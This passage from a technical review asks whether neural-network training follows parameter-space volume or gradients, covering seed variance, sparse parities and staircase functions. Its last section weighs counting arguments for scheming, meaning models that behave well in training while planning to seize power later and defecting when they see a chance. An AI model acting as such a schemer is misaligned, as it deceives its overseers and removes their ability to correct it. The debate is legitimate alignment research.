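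Individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On four-choice questions where two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The models could still be using the same algorithm, because a different seed could change a small model's answer when it gives two options similar probabilities.

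Larger models may agree more on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models with different seeds. These probabilities converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did.

Results for models with over a billion weights depend on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-weight models with eight seeds and found large differences in accuracy on many tasks, although their ability to predict text was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model, with a wider spread of 1.6 points on a grammar test. An average over many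 tasks can hide differences that cancel out. An average over runs can also describe none of them, as in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), where transformers trained on addition fell into a high and a low group when tested on longer numbers.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, the largest population of this kind. Each learned from statements about distances, angles and other relations among 5,175 cities, which appeared only as code names. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate a new kind of angle, using cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and tested it on combinations of the two.

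The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. To match the losses more closely, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached the same loss, but accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The networks differed in performance because they represented the cities differently internally. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, which raised their accuracy from below 10% to 27–28%. Training them to reproduce the good network's outputs didn't help. The volume of a function on the pretraining data would therefore not capture this internal difference, and a forecast would need a separate volume for each kind of internal representation. The ten-seed Pythia models also varied, though less. On two-step questions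 about invented people, accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million.

### Initialization and data order

A seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. McCoy and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and the main PolyPythias runs changed both together. The definition of volume includes the distribution of starting weights but not the order of the data.

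Li and colleagues separated the two factors in their bracket networks and found that they affected the choice of rule about equally. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) did the same for the loss of 300-million-weight language models, with five runs per condition:

| What varied | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
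| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Varying only the starting weights gives about 86% of the variance in the first row, and varying only the data order gives about 77%. If the two effects were independent and additive, these shares would sum to 100%. Five runs give only rough estimates, but the pattern suggests that either change alone is enough to alter the course of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found substantial variation in benchmark accuracy when only the starting weights changed.

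Yang and Park trained 100 networks by pairing the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how well its order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best seed had scored about 41%, but its starting weights averaged 15% with the other orders. Each combination was run only once, so some of this may be noise from other sources, but the results suggest that no set of starting weights does well regardless of data order.

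The PolyPythias release also includes models with 160 million weights that are meant to vary one factor at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how different kinds of text contribute to learning, and found that data order might matter slightly more than initialization. But according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the models labelled as having new starting weights share both their starting weights and their data order with the original Pythia model, so they are slightly disturbed repeats of the same run. By the end of training, they were about as far from the original as the models with a new data order. Comparisons that rely on those labels can't isolate the effect of initialization, but the divergence of these repeats is an example of Kwok and colleagues' butterfly effect.

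### From seed frequencies to volumes

Some variation between runs comes from testing on a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 points remained after correcting for the size of the test set. For the larger model, 2.08 of 2.24 points remained. The standard deviation of 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found on the swapped pairs is too large to explain this way, because a test of just 100 pairs would add at most 5 points.

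Real variation between seeds is also consistent with the volume hypothesis. If one strategy had 70% of the low-loss volume, training that sampled solutions exactly in proportion to volume would find it in about 70 runs out of 100, give or take 5. The hypothesis fails only if the frequencies don't match the volumes. For example, if one strategy had 99% of the volume, it would be almost impossible for 12 runs in 100 to end at the other.

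Testing whether volume explains Juneja and colleagues' split of 88 to 12 would require very precise volume estimates. If the split were proportional to volume, the larger basin would have about seven times the volume of the smaller one, or between 4 and 13 times allowing for chance. BERT has about 110 million weights, so the basins' average widths would differ by only about two parts in 100 million per direction. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude.

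McCoy and colleagues' networks are also poorly suited to this test. Only the classifier's weights, about 2,300 of them, start at random values, and the other 110 million start at the same values in every network. Volume under the usual initialization distribution does not account for this shared starting point, so volume may have little influence here, as in Skalse's example of a network that starts with every weight at zero. Qin and colleagues' networks are better suited because all their weights start at random values.

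Near-even splits between seeds count slightly against the hypothesis. If volumes usually differ by many orders of magnitude, then for most pairs of strategies, nearly all seeds should learn the same one. However, researchers tend to study tasks where seeds disagree, and Qin and colleagues did get near-unanimous results with some datasets. As the data shift from favouring one rule to favouring the other, the two volumes must be equal at some point, and seeds would disagree near that point.

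The width of that zone could provide a test. Suppose that replacing one statement with a centre-embedded one multiplies the volume odds for the hierarchical rule by 1.01. The odds would then go from 1:10 to 10:1 after 463 replacements, less than 1% of the 50,000 statements. If seeds disagreed over a much wider range, something other than volume would have to affect which rule they learn. The factor of 1.01 is invented, and a real test would have to measure it.

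No published study appears to have compared seed frequencies with measured volumes in language models. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around individual trained models but did not count how often training found each strategy. Chen, Wei and colleagues also studied the surroundings of individual models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), and found that larger models tolerate bigger random changes to their weights. The 31-million-weight Pythia model now has a volume estimate and ten training runs with different seeds, but ten runs are too few to measure frequencies well. An observed share of 50% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

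## Sparse parities and staircase functions: when the gradient decides

The main rival to the volume hypothesis is that training finds a solution when the gradient leads to it, however little of weight space the solution occupies. Early gradients could also explain the bracket results, but nobody measured them there. For sparse parities, we can calculate them exactly.

### A task with no partial credit

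In an (n,k) sparse parity, each of the n inputs is −1 or 1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k inputs determine the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of inputs.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂. The guess contains two of the three right inputs, but the product of guess and label is x₁x₂ · x₁x₂x₃ = x₃, because every squared input equals 1. Since x₃ is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, the guess is right exactly half the time. For any other wrong set, the product similarly reduces to the inputs that belong to only one of the two sets, and it averages zero. A guess with the wrong set of inputs therefore matches the label half the time, no matter how many of the right inputs it contains.

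### The size of the early gradient

The gradient of a network can still point to the right inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The loss is the negative of the label times the output. The negative gradient for the weight on each input xᵢ is then the average of label × xᵢ, counting only the examples on which the unit is active.

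When n = 5 and the label is x₁x₂, the unit is active on the 16 of 32 possible examples that contain more 1s than −1s. For the weight on x₁, label × x₁ equals x₂, which is 1 on 11 of those 16 examples and −1 on 5, so the push is (11 − 5)/32 = 3/16. For the weight on x₃, label × x₃ equals x₁x₂x₃, which is 1 on 7 examples and −1 on 9, so the push is −1/16. One gradient step therefore raises the weights on the two inputs in the parity and lowers the other three, although a single ReLU unit can't compute the parity.

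The signal shrinks quickly as n and k grow. The table's last column shows roughly how many examples one must average over before the random error is as small as the signal on the relevant inputs.

| n | k | Push on right inputs | Push on other inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.063 | 13 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |

In general, the number of examples grows as n^(k−1). For odd k ≥ 3, a unit without a threshold term gets no signal from this starting point.

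Barak and colleagues used this calculation to prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The theorem requires an even k, an odd and sufficiently large n, starting weights of −1 or 1, and batches of at least about n^k examples. With batches that large, the right inputs stand out after a single step. They could not prove the same for Gaussian starting weights or small batches, although both worked in their experiments.

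### Hidden progress

Those experiments covered 15 main configurations, including one-hidden-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 units, single units with zigzag or sine-wave activations, and networks that multiply k linear functions together. Every training step used new examples. For n of 10, 20 or 30 and k of 2, 3 or 4, each configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more of four learning rates. Transformers and the narrowest networks also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

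In most configurations, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. One explanation would be that SGD wanders through weight space until it happens on the answer. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this:

- Starting weights are close to a correct solution with a probability that falls exponentially with n, so a blind search of weight space should take far longer than the runs did.
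- Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once. In a million trials, no run finished much sooner than the median.
- Training time depended heavily on the starting weights and only slightly on which examples followed.
- If each unit were a separate searcher, wider networks would keep getting faster. On the (40,3) parity, the gain from extra width levelled off.

They also found that the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value grows during the plateau, while the loss is flat. This distance behaves differently when the labels are pure noise.

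A simplified network shows how steady growth can produce a sudden jump. It splits the inputs into k blocks, computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the sums. Each block contains one right input. When k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the average gradient changes only the three right weights, and each of them follows

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

The right weights take 0.9 units of time to reach 10 and only another 0.09 to reach 100. Accuracy stays near chance until the right weights are large compared with the combined effect of the wrong weights in their blocks.

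This evidence rules out random search as the mechanism, but the volume hypothesis is about where training ends, not how it gets there.

### Limits on learning from averages

Statistical-query lower bounds show why parities remain hard however cleverly an algorithm uses gradients. A statistical query returns the average of some function over all labelled examples, with a small error. Gradient descent on the expected loss relies on queries of this kind, since each partial derivative of the loss is such an average.

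For any function with values from −1 to 1, the squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1. If answers are accurate to within 0.1, at most 100 parities can have a correlation larger than the error, so one query can rule out at most 100 candidates. With 19,600 candidates, a learner needs almost 200 queries in the worst case. For fixed k and error, the number of queries grows as n^k.

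About 15 labels are enough in principle to identify one of 19,600 sets. If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the set quickly from about n examples. It succeeds because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging over them.

These bounds let an adversary choose the errors in the answers, and they guarantee only that some parity is hard for a given algorithm, not that any particular one is. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses both weaknesses. Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise fails on every sufficiently large parity when it trains a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights on the same loss as the single unit above. The loss stays exponentially close to its trivial value unless the number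 of steps or another setting is exponential in k. A network with k + 1 hidden units can compute the parity, but the gradients are so small that the search for the right weights is almost a random walk. The result is informative only for parities over hundreds of inputs.

The choice of starting weights can remove this obstacle. When its weights are −1 or 1, a ReLU unit is active on a simple majority vote, which has a sizeable correlation even with some parities over nearly all the inputs. With Gaussian weights, that correlation is typically exponentially small. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD with ±1 starting weights reaches perfect accuracy on parities that leave out only a few inputs. It also proves that gradient descent on the same loss as above fails when the starting weights are Gaussian and the gradients have limited precision. These results don't distinguish the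 gradient account from the volume account, because changing the initialization distribution changes both the volumes and the gradients.

### Staircase functions

Adding easier terms to the target is another way to provide a signal. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced functions whose complicated terms build on simpler ones. An example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

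Its last term is the same three-input parity as before, but a network learns it much faster when the other two terms are present.

To see why, consider one hidden unit with small weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on these inputs and the activation eˢ, which keeps the constants simple. While the network's output is still small, gradient descent on the staircase approximately follows

du₁/dt = 1, du₂/dt = u₁, du₃/dt = u₁u₂

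The term x₁ makes u₁ grow immediately. Once u₁ is positive, x₁x₂ makes u₂ grow, and then x₁x₂x₃ makes u₃ grow. If the weights start at zero, they are t, t²/2 and t⁴/8 at time t. The third reaches 0.5 at about t = 1.4, regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs.

With x₁x₂x₃ alone, each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, they stay there. In a network with d inputs, starting weights are typically about 1/√d, which gives

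u = 1/(√d − t)

With 10,000 inputs, the weights reach 0.5 only at t = 98. The actual difference in training steps is larger, because the lone term's signal is weaker relative to the noise and SGD has to take smaller steps.

### Leap complexity

The leap complexity of a function measures the size of the gaps in its staircase. When the function is written as a sum of products of inputs and the products are put in order, each product may add inputs that no earlier product contained. The leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any single product adds, under the order that makes this number smallest.

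Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about d steps for a function of leap 1 and about d^(L−1) steps for a function of larger leap L. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, like the Gaussian process, use fixed features.

| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a kernel method |
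|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | at least d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | at least d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | at least d³ |

For d = 1,000, adding the two lower terms would reduce the number of steps from about a million to about a thousand. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on a sum of four products, which had 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each including all the inputs of the one before. The test error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one product after another.

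The strongest theorem for inputs of −1 and 1 concerns functions of leap 1. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn the staircase above but not x₁x₂x₃ alone. The proof assumes a wide network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation, fresh examples, and either small steps or large batches. Almost every other function of leap 1 is also learnable in this sense. The exceptions have special symmetries. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same if you swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. Training preserves this symmetry, so the network can't learn to pair x₁ with x₃ rather than with x₄.

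The step counts for larger leaps are still a conjecture for such inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and certain products and nested sums of products, training the two layers one after the other and limiting the size of the weights. For inputs of −1 and 1, they also proved that any method relying on noisy correlations with the labels needs at least about d^L queries. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) lists the matching lower bound on gradient steps as proved for noisy gradient descent under specific assumptions, and otherwise conjectured.

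### Deeper networks and intermediate steps

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends staircases to functions built over many levels. A merged staircase over k inputs needs only two of these levels, so the new class includes functions with much more structure that a deep network can exploit.

For transformers, worked steps can play the same role as the lower terms of a staircase. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate results, each combining two earlier values. The paper proves that a single update using only the sign of each gradient raises the scores of the two correct values and lowers those of the irrelevant inputs, for all the intermediate steps at once. Breaking a problem into pieces helps less when the pieces are hard. *RL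 for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a chain of three-input parities and argues that the number of examples needed to learn it should grow faster than its length.

### How much volume parity solutions have

The volume estimates for parities are rough. Barak and colleagues argue in a footnote that the probability of a random network correlating noticeably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially in n, because the n − k irrelevant inputs have almost all the influence on the network's output. But a solution's small volume counts against it only if competing solutions have more. Their main experiments use new examples at every step, so eventually only the correct function fits the data. That function then has all the posterior probability, and training finds it. Volume correctly predicts the outcome here, but not how long training takes. A run that never leaves the plateau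 doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers only low-loss solutions.

With a fixed training set, different functions that fit the data can compete. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied the Bayesian posterior of a network with 512 hidden units on the (35,4) parity, comparing an approximate theory with networks trained by Langevin dynamics. With 100 examples, the networks had not picked out the four right inputs, though only one of the 52,360 possible four-input parities would be likely to fit that many labels. Functions of other kinds still dominated the posterior. The networks aligned with the parity abruptly above a critical number of examples, which was below 1,000. Only 9 of the 512 units became strongly correlated with it.

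This is the closest thing to a volume account of sparse parities, and it shows that a posterior can also produce a sudden change. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) reviews a similar, older result for "parity machines", related networks that multiply the signs of several perceptrons. Physicists calculated the volume of weights that fit a set of examples perfectly. Up to a critical number of examples, proportional to the number of inputs, a typical machine in that volume does no better than chance on new examples. Beyond that number, the error drops suddenly. In both cases the jump comes as the number of examples grows, whereas the jump Barak and colleagues found comes during training.

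Göring and colleagues' basic theory predicted roughly when the change would happen but overestimated the error afterwards. They attribute the gap to feedback, in which units that start out better aligned receive larger gradients. They matched the results by letting the prior variance of each input's weights adapt to the data. Their explanation still involves gradients, and they leave open how the posterior relates to the course of training.

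Changing the learning rule is a cleaner way to test whether volume explains learning speed. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the gradient of the hidden-layer weights, and the network learns sparse parities early, whereas plain SGD stays on a long plateau on the same task. The volumes are the same for both methods, as they were for the learning rules in the grokking experiments, so they can't explain the difference in speed.

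The staircase contrast is a less direct test, because adding terms changes the target and therefore the volumes. The staircase also has partial solutions. With squared error, a network that outputs 0 has a loss of 3, and learning the terms one at a time reduces it to 2, 1 and 0. A graded posterior could favour those partial solutions in turn as data accumulate, so the order of learning is consistent with both the volume and gradient accounts. The gap between d and d² steps is harder to explain by volume, since both targets depend on the same three inputs. No one appears to have measured the volumes of the two solutions in the same network.

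### Where volume and gradients agree

Both accounts predict failure for a parity over all n input bits. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) start from a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all input strings. This average is n for the full parity, k for a parity of k bits and about √n for a majority vote.

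Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function, tiny random changes to its weights alter its output substantially. Suppose the transformer outputs −1 or 1, and one makes an arbitrarily small random change to its weights. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least about the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length. For the full parity this is 1, the same error as always outputting 0. This happens because layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a transformer, has to amplify tiny differences strongly, and a slight change to the weights disrupts the amplification. Transformers that compute the full parity are therefore isolated in weight space. Hahn and Rofin conclude that highly sensitive transformers fill only a small volume of that space, which would explain why randomly initialized transformers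 are biased toward simple functions.

Their experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits support the theory. Minima for the full parity became sharper as the inputs got longer, while those for less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude flatter. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-input functions, and the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals. They then trained new transformers on the complete truth tables of both the learned and the original functions. The minima for the learned functions were flatter, even when sharpness was measured only on the partial table used in the first training. Both functions fit that partial table, so the first training had found the one with the flatter minimum, as expected under the volume hypothesis if flatness tracks total volume.

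Both accounts also imply that writing out intermediate steps should make parity easier to learn. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two values. Sensitivity therefore stays low, and Hahn and Rofin found flat minima even for inputs of about 300 bits. The gradient account favors these steps because each is a two-input parity, which has a strong early signal.

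This agreement doesn't extend to sparse parities. The sensitivity of x₁x₂x₃ is 3 however many irrelevant inputs there are, so the theorem's lower bound falls towards zero as n grows. The staircase has a sensitivity of 2 when scaled to the same variance. This difference is small and unrelated to d, so it gives no reason to expect one target to take d times as many steps as the other. Hahn and Rofin's results also describe only the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it.

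### Which circuit computes the parity

Leap complexity predicts which inputs a network will start to use, and when. It rarely predicts which of several circuits will combine them. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), which explains delayed generalization as a competition between a sparse and a dense subnetwork, shows that ReLU networks can compute a three-input parity in several ways. A lookup table uses eight hidden units, one for each pattern of the three inputs. Other designs need only six or four. With X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, a four-unit network can compute

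−1 + ReLU(X + 3) − 2 ReLU(X + 1) + 2 ReLU(X − 1)

where the fourth unit supplies the constant. This zigzag gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 as X goes from −3 to 3 in steps of 2.

The lookup table and the zigzag compute the same target, with the same leap and the same lower bound on queries, so none of the results above favours one over the other. Any bias towards one would have to come from the gradients after the network has found the right inputs, from weight decay, or from the volumes of the two circuits.

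Gradient theory describes how the internal weights develop in some small networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) considers a target made of two ReLU units that respond to different directions in the input. The direction halfway between these two has leap 1 and gives a signal at the start of training, while the direction that separates them has leap 2 and gives a weaker signal. The network therefore learns the halfway direction before it learns to tell the two units apart.

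## The dispute over counting arguments for scheming AI

Some AI safety researchers have used volume reasoning to predict scheming, a mechanism that nobody has measured. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. During training it gives the same outputs as a model that behaves well for other reasons, so the two are like equal-loss solutions with different mechanisms. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways to be a schemer than to be a model that behaves well for other reasons.

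### The argument and its premises

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) uses an analogy credited to Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, and Martin Luther because he is committed to doing what the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. There is only one Christ and a few possible Luthers, but a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

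Carlsmith states the argument as a set of premises in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). An episode here means the period of activity that a training reward covers.

1. Both schemers and non-schemers can get high reward in training.
2. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do so. If training rewards gold coins, it must pursue coins within the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
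3. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, because behaving well now helps it to pursue that goal later.
4. In this sense, "more" schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
5. Other things equal, SGD should therefore be expected to produce a schemer.

Premise 3 holds only if behaving well in training protects the model's goal. Premise 4 requires a way to measure goals, since there seem to be infinitely many, as Carlsmith notes. The step to the conclusion applies the volume hypothesis to goals, so it is an empirical claim about SGD.

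Carlsmith doubts this last step because SGD may favour one class of model over another, however many members each class has. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, you can't infer much about where Bob ate unless you know which food he prefers. Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't give it a definite probability.

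Training might find a non-schemer even if schemer goals vastly outnumbered other goals. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each gradient step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough. But gradient steps can separate the two classes only if the classes differ in reward or in something else that training favours, so the example drops the assumption that they perform equally well.

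### Simplicity measured in bits

Hubinger also gives a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All successful models need much the same world model and planning procedure, so differences in their complexity come mainly from their goals. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, while the other models need a goal that matches a complicated training objective. Hubinger accepts that schemers need extra computation to work out that they should behave well, but expects training to favour simplicity over speed.

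Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million weights. Schemers need these concepts too, because they have to understand what training rewards. They can save weights only on the "pointer" that selects one concept as the goal. With 2^50 concepts, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, the pointer takes up at most one twenty-billionth of the model's weights.

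Such a small reduction in the number of weights would hardly affect reward, but it could greatly change the volume. If each extra bit that the weights must specify halves the volume, 50 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^15. Mingard and colleagues typically found tenfold distortions on MNIST, which are too small to reverse a ratio that large.

Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to defect could require additional weights. If specifying them took 60 bits, non-schemers would have about 1,000 times the volume of schemers, despite the 50 bits that schemers save on their goals. Nobody has estimated either number from a trained network, so we don't know which group has more volume. Hubinger likewise leaves open whether overcoming the bias towards schemers would take 10 bits of selection or 10,000.

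As with the bracket rules, a tiny difference in loss could outweigh the difference in volume. With a million examples, a difference of 0.000035 in average loss would cancel a volume ratio of 2^50.

Carlsmith finds a further consequence of the simplicity version implausible. If training strongly favours simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. If many goals instead have similar volumes, training with different random seeds should produce schemers with different goals.

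### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" overfitting networks.

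Trained networks generalize, even though only a tiny share of the functions that fit their training data do. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% test accuracy is too small for standard software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 10^(−185,000,000).

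Function counting also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but in practice they usually generalize better. Networks can still express functions that generalize badly, since researchers can produce them by poisoning the training data.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments for scheming fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%.

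*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is undefined until someone specifies how the chord is sampled. It is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

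A commenter replied that the process that produces an AI is a matter of fact, and that almost any distribution over the weights of a huge transformer would assign a tiny probability to friendly goals. The post's author answered by analogy that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

Bertrand's paradox is a problem for arguments that count goals without working out how much weight space each one occupies. Low-loss volume avoids this problem because the initialization distribution specifies how to sample the weights. The biological analogy is instead an objection to the volume hypothesis, since a selection process can often find something that random sampling almost never would.

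### Counting weights instead of functions

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound, but said that the argument should count algorithms or parameterizations. If the training points lie on a line, only one function continues the line, while countless others fit the points but depart from the line elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

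Another commenter compared a network to a program file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If memorizing the data takes half the file, the other half can contain anything, so 2^4,000,000 files memorize the data. If a general rule takes only 8,000 bits, 2^7,992,000 files implement it, which is vastly more.

Mingard and colleagues' MNIST comparison supports Hubinger's reply because the functions estimated to occupy the most parameter-space volume generalized well. The overfitting objection therefore refutes arguments that count functions equally, but not arguments that weight them by volume.

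The reply also removes the intuitive support for premise 4. There may be only one Christ if one counts values, but a huge number of weight settings could implement those values. In the question session after the 2022 talk, Hubinger described the relationship between weights and functions as close to one-to-one. In the Boolean experiments, however, functions differed in volume by an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. In response, Belrose said the claim that more weight settings produce schemers than non-schemers is a substantive empirical one and could easily be false.

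Hubinger agreed that counting over actual weight space would be the right approach, but thought that nobody understands that space well enough to do it. Belrose suggested using a Gaussian process. Hubinger liked the idea but warned that it would be hard to relate such low-level properties to deception. A Gaussian process also has no learned circuits, so it could at most estimate the volume of behaviour that looks like scheming, not the volume of the mechanism behind it.

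### What good generalization implies about scheming

In reply to the essay, Carlsmith argued that SGD's success at avoiding overfitting shows that it prefers some kinds of function. Any conclusion about scheming depends on which kinds those are and whether schemers are among them. Simple functions are the obvious candidate, which brings back the question of whether schemers are simpler.

Belrose and Pope suggest that SGD disfavours schemers because networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can succeed. Hahn and Rofin's results offer some support, since they suggest that very sensitive functions take up little of a transformer's parameter space. But Hahn and Rofin average sensitivity over all inputs. If a network with 1,000 binary inputs and one binary output reverses its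 answer on one input in a million, its average sensitivity changes by at most 0.002. A bias against high average sensitivity would therefore hardly affect a schemer that rarely defects.

A later exchange under the essay concerned a network trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the data. Steven Byrnes replied that almost any goal is compatible with good training performance only if a model can scheme, and such simple networks can't. Their generalization is therefore weak evidence about premise 3, which concerns models that can already plan.

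### Goals and algorithms as things to count

Counting goals makes most sense if a model stores its goal separately from the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a "goal slot", because a network specialized for its task usually performs better than one assembled from reusable modules. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. If they are right, one can't calculate the parameter-space volume of schemers by multiplying the number of possible goals by a fixed volume for each. Researchers could test for a goal slot by checking whether changing a few weights gives a model a new goal without impairing its other abilities.

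Hubinger would count algorithms, weighting each by a simplified prior, such as 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. Belrose objected that gradient descent doesn't search over programs of different lengths, because a network has a fixed size and running time. Hubinger answered that most realistic changes to the prior leave the conclusion the same. Neither has shown how closely any such prior matches the volumes that algorithms occupy in a real network's parameter space.

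Belrose also questioned whether there is always a fact about which algorithm a network runs. If there isn't, "the volume of schemers" has no definite value until someone chooses a criterion for scheming. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows that such a choice can matter a great deal.

Part of the question does not depend on identifying algorithms. If the inputs include opportunities to seize power, a schemer that would take one computes a different function from an honest model. The volume of networks that behave well in training but badly on a specified set of other inputs is therefore well defined. That volume also includes networks that misbehave because they learned a faulty rule rather than because they are following a plan, so it is only an upper bound on the volume of schemers that would defect on those inputs.

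### Measuring the volume of scheming

In a related discussion, an advocate of singular learning theory argued that the theory can already make predictions about volume using the LLC. A critic asked whether the advocate's example applied to deep learning in general. The advocate conceded that it linked the LLC to inductive biases in only one setting, but expected broader predictions to follow.

Applying the method to scheming would require a schemer and a non-schemer with the same architecture and nearly the same loss. With a million training examples, a volume ratio of 2^50 corresponds to an LLC gap of about 2.5, far less than the error of 20 that results from misestimating an LLC of 1,000 by 2%.

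Even an exact local learning coefficient (LLC) describes only one region of parameter space. If each of 2^50 goals produced a separate region of schemers, and each of these regions was as large as the single region of non-schemers, the LLCs would be equal, but schemers would have 2^50 times the total volume. Testing premise 4 would therefore require estimating the number of regions as well as the size of each.

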